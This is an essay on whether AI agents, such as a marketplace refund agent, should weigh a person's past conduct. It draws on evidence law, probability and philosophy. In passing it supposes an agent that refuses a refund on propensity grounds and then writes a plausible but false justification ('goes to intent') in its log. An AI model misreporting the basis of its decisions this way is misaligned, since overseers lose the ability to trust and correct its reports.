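# Should AI agents infer a person's trustworthiness from their past behavior?

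## The question and the rule against propensity evidence

People deciding whether to trust someone usually look at what that person has done before. Lawyers call this a propensity inference. It uses a person's past acts to infer a trait, and the trait to infer what the person did or will do on a particular occasion. Common-law courts usually forbid it when the question is whether someone committed a particular act. Employers, lenders and online marketplaces make it every day, and they increasingly leave it to AI systems, which can read a far longer history than a clerk would have time for. People disagree about whether those systems should make the inference, and under what conditions.

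### A refund dispute

Suppose an AI agent settles refund disputes for an online marketplace. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The seller replies that the kettle left the warehouse intact. The agent has both messages, a photograph and the courier's delivery scan. It also has her record, the stored history of her conduct on the site, which includes one earlier dispute that the marketplace flagged as suspicious. Should the agent count that flag against her?

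If it does, the reasoning takes two steps. She made a suspicious claim before, so she is the sort of customer who cheats on refunds (acts to trait). She is that sort of customer, so she is probably cheating now (trait to act). Either step can fail on its own. The step from acts to trait fails if the flag was a mistake, say because a courier lost the parcel and the marketplace blamed her. It also fails if she did cheat once, in a bad month, but the episode reveals nothing lasting about her. The step from trait to act fails if even habitual cheats cheat only occasionally, and otherwise claim refunds for things like kettles that really did arrive cracked.

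Some invented numbers show what the flag might be worth. Suppose that 5% of all refund claims are fraudulent. This is the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present before anyone knows anything about the individual. Suppose also that 30% of fraudulent claimants have an earlier flagged dispute, against 5% of honest ones. The flag is then six times more common among the fraudulent than among the honest, and statisticians call that six the likelihood ratio. To update on the flag, turn the base rate into odds and multiply:

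1/19 × 6 = 6/19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

In the same example, 500 out of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 150 of those come from people with a flag. The other 9,500 are honest, and 475 of those come from people with a flag. So of the 625 claims from flagged people, 150 (24%) are fraudulent.

The flag raises the probability of fraud nearly fivefold, from 5% to 24%, so an agent that ignores it loses useful information. But the flag is far from proof that this customer is lying, since 475 of the 625 flagged claimants are honest. An agent that refused every flagged claim would turn away about three honest customers for each cheat it caught. It would also still pay out on 350 of the 500 fraudulent claims, because most of the cheats in this example have clean records. The probability also depends on the base rate of fraud, so an agent can't assume that a flag means the same thing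 in every marketplace. The same flag raises the probability to just under 6% on a site where 1% of claims are fraudulent, and to 60% where 20% are.

### Rules 403 and 404

An American federal court would usually keep the flag from the jury if its only use were to suggest that she cheats. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the rules behind this result, as they stood in December 2024.

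Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A flag that moves a probability from 5% to 24% passes this test easily. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence only when certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value, which is how much it should change the probability of the fact in dispute. In a close case, therefore, the jury hears the evidence. The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, delay and wasted time. Unfair prejudice is the danger that the evidence will move the decision by more than its probative value justifies, or for an improper reason.

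With some exceptions, Rule 404 bars propensity evidence without letting the judge weigh whether a particular piece of it is worth hearing. Rule 404(a)(1) bars evidence of a person's character, or of a character trait, when its purpose is to show that the person acted in keeping with it at the time in dispute. Rule 404(b)(1) extends the bar to evidence of "any other crime, wrong, or act" when a party offers it to prove character and, through character, conduct. In the kettle case, (a)(1) would stop a seller from testifying that the customer is a known liar, and (b)(1) would stop the marketplace from bringing up the earlier dispute to suggest the same thing.

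The ban also applies in civil cases. Goode (2024) notes that it comes up often in civil rights and employment discrimination cases and affects many other kinds of civil suit. If a dispute over a kettle reached a federal jury, the marketplace could not argue that the customer lied before and is therefore lying now, although its own refund agent can reason that way every few seconds.

Rule 404(b)(2) allows evidence of other acts for "another purpose", such as motive, opportunity, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge, identity, absence of mistake or lack of accident. Bavli (2022), in *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence*, argues that this clarifies the ban and is not an exception to it. The test is whether the reasoning relies on a character trait. If a burglar once got past a particularly complex alarm system, the earlier burglary shows that he knows how, regardless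 of his morals. The refund agent might likewise find that the customer sent the same photograph of the same cracked kettle in March. It could then compare the two pictures and reject the claim without judging her character. In criminal cases the prosecutor must give written notice of the permitted purpose and the reasoning behind it, normally before trial.

The distinction between forbidden and permitted uses of past conduct is harder to apply than it looks. In *Turley v. State Farm*, an insurance case that Bavli discusses, a federal appeals court held that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence of the plaintiff's earlier conspiracy to defraud an insurer. The court said the evidence went to intent, knowledge and absence of mistake. But for the most part, an old fraud is evidence of a person's intent today only if one assumes that the person is inclined to fraud, which is the inference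 the rule forbids. Bavli finds the same reasoning in drug, arson and discrimination cases, and quotes appellate opinions that openly treat (b)(2) as an exception to the ban. *Character Assassination* (Capra and Richter, 2018) proposed amending the rule to restore the ban. AI agents would raise the same problem. A company could forbid its agent to infer dishonesty from old disputes, and the agent could still refuse the refund and write in its log that the flag "goes to intent".

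Rule 404 is not about to change. The U.S. Supreme Court last amended it in 2020, and its *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2026) concern only Rule 801, on hearsay. Rule 609, which lets lawyers use past convictions to attack a witness's truthfulness, may change. In September 2026 the rules committee of the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policy-making body, recommended a stricter test for defendants who testify: courts would admit a conviction that did not involve falsehood only if its probative value substantially outweighed the risk of unfair prejudice. Rulemakers were also still considering a new Rule 707 on evidence that AI systems produce, which would not govern what those systems may infer about people outside court.

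### The reason given in *Michelson*

The standard explanation for why a court would refuse to hear evidence it admits is relevant comes from *Michelson v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1948. Solomon Michelson stood trial for bribing a federal revenue agent. He admitted handing over the money but said the agent had demanded it, so the verdict depended on which of the two the jury believed. Michelson called five witnesses to testify to his good reputation. The prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard that police arrested him in 1920, 27 years before the trial, for receiving stolen goods. None had. The judge told the jurors not to treat the arrest as a fact and to use the question only to judge how much the witnesses knew.

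The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that a defendant who brings up his own good reputation opens the whole subject to the other side. In a passage that lawyers remember, Justice Robert Jackson explained why the prosecution could not have raised the subject first. He wrote that character is relevant but is said to "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors who hear of a bad past may decide from that alone, which denies the defendant a fair chance to answer the particular charge. He added that excluding such evidence also tends to prevent confusion of the issues and unfair surprise.

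This is a claim about how people reason, and Jackson supported it with "practical experience" and legal treatises. Experiments with jurors came later. The claim is still precise enough to put into numbers. Bavli divides the unfair prejudice behind Rule 404 into two risks. One is that the factfinder gives the record too much weight. In the refund example, the flag's correct likelihood ratio is 6. If whoever decides the refund request treats it as 60, the odds of fraud become 60 to 19, a probability of about 76%. Overweighting one old dispute makes the customer look about three times more likely to be cheating than honest, when the reverse is true.

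The other risk is that the factfinder punishes the person for the earlier act, or demands less proof because of it. Better calibration would not prevent this, because it can happen even when the factfinder estimates the probability correctly. A reviewer may accept that the chance of fraud is only 24% and still refuse the refund because he thinks a flagged customer no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt.

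If the ban existed only because jurors overweigh records, there would be no reason to apply it to a decision-maker that gave the flag its correct weight of six. Whether any current AI agent does so is an empirical question. Bavli doubts that accuracy alone can justify a blanket ban, since the prejudice would have to substantially outweigh the probative value across the board. On his reading, Rule 404 also expresses a principle that courts should judge people for what they did and not for who they are, even when this makes verdicts less accurate on average. If that principle is sound, it applies to a perfectly calibrated machine as much as to a jury.

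Common-law countries set different limits on propensity evidence. In England, the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* takes what its official notes call an "inclusionary approach", under which relevant evidence of a defendant's bad character is admissible by any of several routes unless the court finds that it would make the proceedings too unfair. Canadian courts follow the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Handy (J.)* and weigh the probative value of such evidence against its prejudicial effect, though the legal paper *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do* stresses that evidence resting on general propensity alone still fails this test.

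The American rule also bans a use of "character" without defining the term. Simon-Kerr (2023), in *A New Baseline for Character Evidence*, points out that the Federal Rules have gone fifty years without a definition, and that scholars who have tried to supply one have not agreed. One explanation in the literature is that the drafters thought everybody more or less knew what it meant. Jurors may get by on that, but a programmer who wanted an agent to comply with Rule 404 could not, because they would have to decide whether a seller rating of 3.1 stars or a late payment is evidence of character. Trustworthiness, meaning how likely a person is to act honestly and keep to the rules in the matter at hand, is a narrower and more workable notion. It can differ from one matter to another, so someone who pads refund claims may be scrupulous about rent.

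### Past acts and future conduct

The flag is relevant to two decisions about the customer. The marketplace must decide whether the kettle arrived cracked, and it may also want to decide whether to keep giving her instant refunds, which are issued before anyone inspects the goods.

Whether the kettle was cracked is a decision about a past act, and a finding against her amounts to an accusation. The same is true of criminal verdicts, fraud findings and bans for misconduct. Whether to offer her instant refunds is a decision about future conduct, like hiring, lending or granting access to a building. The marketplace can estimate what she will do without accusing her of anything, and the only evidence about her in particular is what she has done so far.

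Rule 404 governs only decisions about past acts, and only in court. It forbids inferring from someone's character that they "acted" in a certain way on a particular occasion. It does not apply to the employer who calls an applicant's referee or the homeowner who asks the neighbours about a builder, both of whom Bavli mentions as ordinary users of the inference. Federal judges also read a defendant's criminal history when they set bail or pass sentence, where the rules of evidence do not apply. The contrast between strict courts and a careless marketplace is therefore partly an illusion, because courts applying the rule are deciding what someone did, while employers and homeowners are often predicting what someone will do.

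That is only partly true, though. The refund agent is making a finding about a past act, as a jury does, and no rule of evidence binds it. Software also makes it easy to treat the two questions as one. Suppose the marketplace computes a risk score for each customer to decide who gets instant refunds, and somebody later gives that score to the agent that rules on disputes. The agent would then be using a forecast of what a customer will do as evidence of what she did, and a customer who loses her refund may never find out.

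### Three kinds of AI system and three positions

These questions arise in different uses of AI systems. Some systems screen job applicants or prospective tenants to decide who goes forward, often with convictions, evictions or references in the file. These decisions are about future conduct, and the system usually has no history with the person. Other systems use fraud and risk scores to rank customers, payments or claims by suspicion, and a human or another program decides what to do at each level. A score can be used for either kind of decision, which is how the mix-up with the refund agent comes about.

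Other systems act, such as the refund agent or a personal assistant that carries out tasks. Many of these now have persistent memory, meaning notes or transcripts kept from earlier sessions with a person. An assistant might have a note that a user claimed to be a nurse in March and a locksmith in May, each time to get an answer it would otherwise have withheld. In June the same user says she is a pharmacist and asks about dosages. Nobody designed the assistant as a screening tool, and no one set a threshold or chose which entries should matter. It will still draw some conclusion from the history when it answers her, unless its developer has told it not to.

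There are three positions on how an AI system should use a person's record of past behavior. The first is that it should ignore the record and judge each claim or request only on the evidence about that claim or request. The second is that it should weigh each piece of history by how much it improves the system's estimate. The third is that it may draw an inference from an entry in the record only if the entry meets requirements set in advance, for instance that it is accurate, recent and close to the matter at hand, and that the person has had a chance to answer it.

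## The case for judging the act and ignoring the record

In the kettle example, the customer's flag raises the probability of fraud from 5% to 24%. People who want the refund agent to ignore the flag have a stronger case if they accept that it is evidence of fraud and argue that the marketplace still shouldn't use it to decide whether her kettle arrived cracked.

One popular statistical argument for ignoring records doesn't work. In January 1995 Alan Dershowitz, who helped write O.J. Simpson's defense brief, said on television that evidence of Simpson's violence toward his wife was "massively irrelevant" to whether he murdered her, because 99.9% of people who abuse their spouses never kill them. Park explains the mistake in *Character Evidence Issues in the O.J. Simpson Case*. The court already knew that somebody had murdered Nicole Brown Simpson, so the useful figure is how often the husband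 is the killer when a battered wife is murdered. The statistician I.J. Good put that at between a third and a half. In the same way, a flagged customer may cheat on only one purchase in a thousand, but an agent judging a refund claim needs to know how often such a customer's refund claims are dishonest.

### Cases and persons

This position rests on the principle that "we try cases, rather than persons". Bavli quotes the phrase from *United States v. Gomez*, a federal appeal in which the court quoted it from a 1988 Michigan decision. Agents had tapped the phones of a Chicago cocaine supplier and recorded his dealings with a Milwaukee reseller known as Güero. The calls led them to a house that Nicolas Gomez shared with his brother-in-law, and Gomez's defense was that the brother-in-law was Güero. To prove that Gomez was Güero, prosecutors told the jury about a small amount of cocaine that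 agents had found in his bedroom when they arrested him, almost four weeks after the last deal.

The trial judge admitted the cocaine as evidence of identity, one of the permitted purposes. In *United States v. Nicolas Gomez*, Judge Sykes (2014) wrote for the full appeals court that the party offering such evidence must name a permitted purpose and also show how the evidence serves it through a "propensity-free chain of reasoning". The court held that the trial judge should have excluded the cocaine, because it pointed to Gomez rather than his brother-in-law mainly on the assumption that a man who has cocaine is the sort of man who deals in it.

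A marketplace could apply this test when an agent writes "goes to intent" in its log. It could require the agent to explain how the old dispute is relevant to the kettle without relying on the customer's character, and discard the flag if the agent can't. The check would be imperfect, because an agent can write a plausible explanation for a decision it reached in some other way.

Applying the principle did not hurt the prosecution in *Gomez*. The conviction stood because Gomez had given law enforcement the phone number that Güero was using and later identified his own voice on the recordings. Refund disputes rarely come with such strong evidence. Often the AI agent has two conflicting stories and a photograph, and the person's record may be the most informative evidence available.

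The rule's age is not much of an argument for it either. Simon-Kerr quotes David Leonard's description of it as one of the oldest principles of Anglo-American law, but a footnote in Levanon (2019), *‘Bad character’, tragic errors and deep ignorance*, cites research that traces the English rule to an unreported case of 1810. The subtitle of Leonard (1998), *In Defense of the Character Evidence Prohibition*, calls what the rule prevents "trial by character". Tillers (2010), *What on Earth Is the Character Evidence Rule About*, calls the ban "one of the great enigmas of the law of evidence" and describes its theoretical basis as obscure.

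### Reasons that survive an accurate judge

Some of the rationales Park surveys no longer apply once the decision-maker weighs evidence correctly, and the ones that still apply are a firmer basis for ignoring the record. The risk of overweighting the record, which Park calls inferential error prejudice, is one that no longer applies. Park thinks scholars have made too much of it. In his view a jury is probably a better fact-finder than a judge, so a judge who hides evidence to save jurors from a factual mistake is the weaker fact-finder guiding the stronger. Redmayne (2003), in *The Relevance of Bad Character*, also questions the usual claim that a defendant's past is either irrelevant or unduly prejudicial, and tests it against psychological research and reoffending statistics.

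The risk of punishing someone for an old offense remains. Park treats it as a form of nullification prejudice, in which jurors draw the right inference but then decide on a ground the law forbids. He imagines a lawsuit over a death in which the law compensates the family only for lost financial support. The family shows a deathbed video to prove they were close. The jurors may judge correctly how close they were, then award money for grief. Software offers a partial remedy that courts lack, because the agent can report a probability of fraud and a separate program can apply the same cutoff to everyone.

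Unfair surprise is harder to prevent through better design. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought it was the main reason for the ban. A person who comes to answer one accusation can't also prepare to answer for everything she has ever done. Park doubts that advance notice fully solves this, since notice early enough to help would be so burdensome that it would amount to excluding the evidence. The refund customer has a worse problem, because she may not know that the agent is considering her old dispute, and she has probably thrown away whatever would have cleared her. Even an agent that gives such flags the correct weight on average can't identify hers as a courier's mistake.

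Park also argues that examining character properly takes more time and money than a trial can spare. An AI agent can read ten years of disputes in seconds, but somebody still has to find out whether the marketplace ruled correctly in each one. Park adds a related argument from Dale Nance, that excluding weak evidence pushes the parties to produce better evidence. If a marketplace can easily settle disputes by relying on flags, it has little reason to make sellers photograph kettles before packing them.

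These are good reasons for caution, but money and effort could address most of them. They don't establish that judging someone by her character is wrong in itself. Bavli's reading of Rule 404 requires that claim, which needs a philosophical argument.

### Freedom to do otherwise

A finding of fraud is an accusation, and blaming someone makes sense only if she could have acted differently. David Wasserman builds on this idea in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* (1991), objecting that a court that infers guilt from a defendant's past disregards his capacity to depart from it, and so fails to respect him as an autonomous person. In *Against Racial Profiling* (2017) and related papers, Amit Pundik develops this into something closer to a charge that such a court is inconsistent.

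In the kettle case, Pundik's argument implies that the marketplace can't consistently blame the customer for a false claim and infer from the old flag that the claim is false, at least not in the same decision. Blaming her requires treating the claim as her free choice, while the inference requires treating it as something her character produced.

But free conduct is often predictable. If you leave your wallet with an honest friend, you can be confident of getting it back, even though the friend is free to keep it. To forecast from past behavior, you need to assume only that people tend to choose as they did before, not that anything forced their choices. Courts also regularly hear evidence of motive. A prosecutor can offer an accountant's gambling debts as evidence of embezzlement without suggesting that the accountant couldn't resist.

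In reply, a defender can drop the claim about free will and keep the one about respect. On this view, when the marketplace accuses a customer, it owes her the same starting point as everyone else and should count only what she did this time against her. The gambling debt is different because it gave the accountant a reason to steal on this occasion, while the flag suggests only that the customer is the type to make false claims. The objection doesn't defeat this version, since predictable people can still be owed a fresh hearing. But the argument hardly applies to withdrawing instant refunds, which accuses nobody, and it leaves open how many false claims the marketplace should pay to show this respect.

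### Evidence that the act leaves behind

Another argument rests on a distinction that Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) draw in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* between diagnostic evidence, which the act causes, and predictive evidence, which precedes the act and makes it more likely. A burglar's fingerprint on a safe is diagnostic because the burglary put it there. Youth and poverty are predictive, and Di Bello and colleagues put prior bad acts in the same category.

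The old flag doesn't cause the customer to cheat today. If it is informative, something else about her, perhaps a habit or a shortage of money, led to both disputes. Even so, nothing that happened to this kettle put the flag on her account. A photograph reused from March would be different. Her old file would help the agent spot the match, but the match would result from what she did today.

Lippke (2008), in *Criminal Record, Character Evidence, and the Criminal Trial*, also argues that traces of a crime should have priority over character in deciding guilt. But he concedes that character evidence is more useful for deciding whether a crime happened than for deciding who committed it. Refund disputes are mostly about whether anything dishonest happened, so this concession counts against ignoring the record.

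The source of evidence might matter because it affects who bears the risk of error. Among customers whose current claims are honest, only those with a flag risk losing a refund because of it. Di Bello and colleagues find this argument promising but too broad. Suppose a burglar leaves a size 10 footprint. Among innocent people, only those with size 10 feet now risk a wrongful conviction, yet using the footprint isn't unfair to them. Di Bello and colleagues respond that shoe size becomes incriminating only once investigators have found a print at the scene, whereas a profile, such as a violent childhood, counts against a person before anyone has looked there. The customer's flag is like the profile because it already counted against her when she ordered the kettle.

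Even so, Di Bello and colleagues reject a rule that would admit only diagnostic evidence. They think it would exclude too much, since predictive evidence often helps to explain what happened and why. They also think diagnostic evidence can be unfair, and imagine witnesses who always tell the truth but will testify only against Black defendants. They instead defend the principle that an innocent person's race, gender or class should not raise the risk of conviction. This is narrower than a ban on records, since a record that met this standard could be used fairly.

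In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher assess the same kind of evidence differently, by asking whether a belief is sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not have held it if it had been false. Suppose the agent concludes that the customer is lying because somebody has edited the crack into her photograph. It would not have reached that conclusion if she had been telling the truth, because there would have been no edit. If the agent relies on the flag instead, it would have reached the same conclusion even if she had been telling the truth, because the flag would still have been there, so when it is right about her, it is right by luck.

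An agent rarely relies on the flag alone. A blurry photograph may make it somewhat suspicious, and the flag may then make it suspicious enough to refuse a refund, so the decision depends partly on what happened. But in such cases the flag still determines the outcome. If two honest customers send equally blurry photographs and only one is flagged, the other gets her money back and the flagged customer doesn't, though nothing about either kettle explains the difference.

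It is less clear why a marketplace should prefer sensitive beliefs to fewer mistakes. Enoch and his co-authors don't think courts should sacrifice accuracy for the sake of knowledge itself. Their practical defense of sensitivity, like Chris Sanchirico's account of the character rule, is about incentives. They argue that people have less reason to obey the law if the evidence against them would be the same whatever they did. So the argument for sensitivity depends on an empirical claim about how people respond to being judged on their records.

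The hardest cases for this position are records in which an unlikely event keeps recurring. Bavli describes *Rex v. Smith*, an English case of 1915, in which a man whose wife had drowned in her bath said it was an accident. The court allowed evidence that two women he married later had also drowned in their baths. Similarly, suppose that 2% of kettles arrive cracked and a customer reports a cracked kettle three times in a row. If she is honest and the breakages are independent, the chance of three cracked kettles in a row is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 125,000. An agent that can't see earlier claims would treat the third as routine.

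Some lawyers, among them Edward Imwinkelried, hold that this kind of reasoning is about coincidence, not character. If so, someone who wants to ignore character can still count the kettles. Bavli instead regards such evidence as character evidence and proposes an exception for it, with judges weighing its probative value against the prejudice it would cause. Whichever of them is right, a literal rule of ignoring the record would hide the pattern. It would have kept the jury from hearing about the other two baths, which makes it difficult to defend.

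### When nobody knows how the record is weighed

Levanon's defense of excluding a person's record begins with the mistakes it can cause. She considers a defendant whose past crimes make it likely that he will offend again. He resists and commits no new crime, but a court wrongly convicts him because people with his record usually reoffend. Levanon sees this as a tragedy in Aristotle's sense, since the man is convicted because of the same odds that he almost heroically beat. She suggests that this may make the wrongful conviction particularly unfair to him.

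She then argues that nobody knows how often such evidence leads to error, and that probably nobody can find out. Without probabilities, a court can't work out which policy gives the best results on average, so Levanon turns to maximin, a cautious rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad. The worst outcome of admitting the record is the tragic conviction, while the worst outcome of excluding it is that a guilty person may go free. On the usual view that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, maximin favors exclusion. Levanon accepts that this means losing some good evidence.

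In the refund dispute, maximin gives the same answer. Using the flag could lead the agent to treat an honest woman as a cheat, while ignoring it could cost the marketplace a kettle. Unlike in Levanon's example, though, the honest person is not an exception, since 76% of flagged claimants are honest on the kettle figures. Wrongly refusing her is less tragic than Levanon's example but would happen much more often.

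What maximin recommends also depends on which outcome counts as worst. If a website that matches parents with babysitters ignores records, the worst result is an injured child, so under maximin the website should read every record it can find. The argument therefore supports ignoring the record where a false accusation is the worst possible harm, as it often is in criminal trials, but can support the opposite elsewhere.

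This argument is weaker for AI models to the extent that developers can measure how they use the record. A jury deliberates in private and hears only one case, but a developer can run the same refund dispute through an agent a thousand times with the flag in the file and a thousand times with the record left out. Suppose the agent puts the probability of fraud at 5% without the record and at 50% with the flag. The odds have risen from 1/19 to 1, so the agent is treating the flag as if its likelihood ratio were 19, when the correct figure in the example is 6. The developer can see the error and try to correct it, so the ignorance is less deep, and there is less reason to use a rule designed for people who have no probabilities to work with.

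However, the correct figure is 6 only because the example stipulates it. A real marketplace would have to estimate it from old disputes, and it would know which of those claims were fraudulent only if it had ruled on them correctly. If agents treat flagged customers as liars, their rulings create new flags, which then seem to confirm that flagged customers lie. The test results also apply only to the model version and kind of dispute that the developer tested. So for AI agents, Levanon's argument supports ignoring the record until someone has made these measurements and checked them against cases where the truth came out independently, which is hard to do.

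### Against predicting individuals

The arguments so far mostly concern decisions about past acts. The closest thing to a ban on the other side, where a marketplace decides whether to keep offering someone instant refunds, comes largely from computer scientists. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), criticize systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that individual on the strength of the prediction. One example is COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that such systems fail by the standards their own developers set, and they raise seven objections, which apply to instant refunds roughly as follows:

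- A good prediction doesn't settle what to do. A high risk of fraud doesn't tell the marketplace whether to cut the customer off or just ask her for a photograph.
- Developers often can't measure what they care about. The marketplace wants to predict fraud, but its data record flags.
- The data rarely match the setting in which the system will work, because customers and frauds change.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method.
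- Systems often work worse for some groups than for others, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully repair this.
- Giving people a real chance to contest a decision undermines the efficiency that made the system attractive.
- People change their behavior in order to get a better score.

Wang and her co-authors examined eight consequential systems and found that the objections applied to all of them. They conclude that developers, rather than critics, should bear the burden of proof on whether such a system is harmful.

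A marketplace can decide when to give instant refunds without predicting how any particular customer will behave. It could give everyone instant refunds on cheap goods and inspect all returns of expensive ones, or it could inspect returns at random. If someone must instead judge each customer, a clerk who goes by instinct is predicting too, usually without a published error rate. Better data could also weaken most of the seven objections, since they are matters of degree. But a marketplace that hasn't tried either policy has little basis for claiming that prediction is necessary.

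The argument targets systems that developers trained to predict a specified outcome, so it applies more easily to some AI agents than to others. An assistant with persistent memory may distrust a user because of something she typed in an earlier conversation, though nobody asked it to predict anything about her or checked how often such suspicions are right. The worries about measurement and contestability seem stronger in that case, since she has no score to dispute. However, the argument concerns prediction more than records. It would apply equally to a system that predicted fraud from a customer's choice of web browser, and it would not apply to a published rule that three proven false claims end a customer's instant refunds, even though that rule depends entirely on her record.

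## The case for using any history that predicts

The opposite view is that an AI system should use any part of a person's history that makes its estimate more accurate. The argument is much older than AI. In his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the rules that keep relevant evidence from the people who decide cases. He wanted courts to find facts as people do in daily life, by considering everything relevant and relying on experience, an approach lawyers call free proof. Posner (1999) notes in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that Bentham would still have let a judge exclude a particular item for causing too much "vexation, expense, and delay".

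Fisher (2023), in *Truth, Reason, Justice, and Evidence Law*, argues against free proof but reports that it is gaining ground. American judges who sit without a jury routinely depart from the rules of evidence, and she counts England's 2003 reform of bad-character evidence as another step toward free proof. In her account, both sides want accurate verdicts. Supporters of free proof expect more evidence to bring courts closer to the truth, while defenders of the traditional rules think some kinds of evidence mislead so regularly that courts do better without them. This disagreement is empirical, and the answer could differ between juries and machines.

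Even if decision-makers do overrate records, there are remedies besides hiding them. Fisher mentions critics who would instead require supporting evidence. Under such a rule, a refund agent could see that the customer had been flagged, but could refuse her refund only if it also found something wrong with the claim itself.

### Goode and Posner on the ban

Goode argues in *The Case For Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* that judges in civil cases should decide under Rule 403 whether to admit each piece of character evidence. He argues that courts developed the ban on such evidence to protect criminal defendants and extended it to civil cases without much thought. Police tend to investigate people with records, so an innocent defendant may be on trial because of his record, and jurors are unlikely to realize this. Contract disputes don't start because one party has a police record.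 Civil parties also exchange evidence before trial, which removes most of the surprise, and the past acts at issue are usually less inflammatory than crimes.

One of his examples is Alan Sandifer, a keen bow hunter who died after a metal rod on his compound bow pierced his skull while he was alone in a room. His family blamed a design defect, and the manufacturer said he must have put his head inside the bow. An expert thought the two explanations equally likely on the physical evidence. Six people were ready to testify that Sandifer was careful with bows, but the trial court excluded their testimony and the family lost. The ban can exclude evidence of a good record as easily as evidence of a bad one. If the refund agent ignored all history, it would also ignore the forty purchases that a customer never complained about.

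Goode also thinks the ban distorts how judges weigh evidence that has another, permitted use. A man named Mathis sued a car dealership for discrimination, claiming that it never interviewed him after he applied for a job. The dealership said he never applied. It wanted to show that he had sued six other dealerships, three of which said he had taken the application form away and not returned it. The appeals court accepted that this evidence might reveal a plan to harass dealerships, but upheld the decision to exclude it, partly because jurors might conclude that someone who had brought bad claims before was doing so again. Goode objects that the evidence is informative because it supports that conclusion, so the court treated its value as a reason to exclude it.

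His most useful point for AI agents is that decision-makers still judge character when they can't see a person's record. Jurors look for signs of it in a person's clothes, manner or race, and lawyers coach their clients accordingly. The civil ban removes only evidence of what the person has done, which Goode considers more informative and less prone to bias than the signs that remain. A refund agent without the customer's record would still have her spelling, her tone and probably her name, and it might judge her by those instead of considering only the kettle. It might still do so with the record restored, but a developer could test for that.

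Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, argues that a court should gather evidence until the next item would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. He considers a criminal record relevant but weak evidence. Courts punish repeat offenders more heavily, and if the heavier sentences deter them, people with records may be no more likely to offend than anyone else. (This reasoning applies less to a customer seeking a refund, who risks no more by cheating a second time than she did the first.) He worries more that jurors will convict on thin evidence because they assume the defendant has got away with other crimes. He therefore leans toward keeping prior crimes out of criminal trials, so economic reasoning doesn't automatically favor admitting all relevant evidence.

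### Good's theorem

The mathematical support for this position comes from I.J. Good, the statistician who answered Dershowitz. In 1967 he published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's choice. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey also did so in an unpublished note.

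The refund example shows how the theorem works. Suppose the kettle costs $30 and the agent has three options:

- It can pay at once, which loses $30 if the claim is false.
- It can ask for the kettle back and inspect it, which costs $5 and always reveals the truth.
- It can refuse, which costs the marketplace $20 in lost business if the customer was honest.

As before, 500 of every 10,000 claims are false, and 625 come from flagged customers, including 150 of the false ones.

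An agent that can't see the flags should pay everybody. It loses $30 on each of the 500 false claims, or $15,000. An agent that can see them should still pay the customers without a flag, which costs $10,500 because 350 of their claims are false. But it should inspect the flagged customers' kettles, which costs $3,125, because paying those customers without inspection would cost $4,500. The total falls to $13,625, so the flags save the marketplace $1,375 without the agent refusing anybody because of a flag.

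The general proof follows the same steps. Sorting the claims by record doesn't change what a single policy costs: paying everybody still loses $4,500 on one group and $10,500 on the other. But an agent that has sorted them can choose the best action for each group. It could always choose the same action for both, so it can't expect to do worse than before, and it does better whenever a different action suits one of the groups. If *a* stands for an action, *e* for what the record shows, P for probability and EU for expected value, then:

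max over *a* of [Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*)] ≤ Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* given *e*)]

The left side is the value of choosing one action for everybody, and the right side is the value of looking first and then choosing. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, stresses that the result holds whatever the decision-maker values. Even if a marketplace counted the $30 that a wrongly refused customer loses, it would still have reason to look at the flag.

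In 1985 the statistician Dennis Lindley applied this reasoning to the ban on bad-character evidence then in force in English law. *The principle of total evidence reprised*, by Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, quotes his conclusion that cost should be "the only reason for ruling evidence to be inadmissible". Lindley thought he might have overlooked some material fact in applying the theory to trials, and he did not say that the law was wrong.

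### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the agent weighs the information correctly. Suppose it gives the flag ten times its proper weight, as in the earlier example, and puts the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent at 76%. It then expects refusing a flagged claim to cost about $4.80 on average, slightly less than an inspection, so it refuses them all. It turns away 475 honest customers, losing $20 on each. Adding the $10,500 lost on customers without a flag brings the total loss to $20,000, $5,000 more than if the agent had never seen a flag. The theorem's assumption is at issue in disputes over how well past behavior predicts and how jurors and AI models weigh it. Justin Sevier's experiments with mock jurors are part of that debate.

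Too much evidence can also cause errors. In one of Posner's models, the benefit of evidence grows in proportion to its amount, while the confusion it causes grows with the square of that amount. Past some point, each new item makes the verdict less accurate, even if it costs nothing to produce. The same could happen to an agent that reads ten years of chat logs before deciding about one kettle.

The theorem also assumes that the information is free. Looking up a flag costs almost nothing, but someone has to keep the flags accurate. In the example, the flags save $1,375 on 625 claims, or $2.20 each. If keeping them accurate cost more than that, the marketplace would do better to ignore them. Fisher points out that a court concerned with cost could exclude a record that would make verdicts more accurate, because examining old misconduct widens the dispute. People who want checks and a right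 of reply before a system uses a record are partly arguing that it always costs something to make a history usable.

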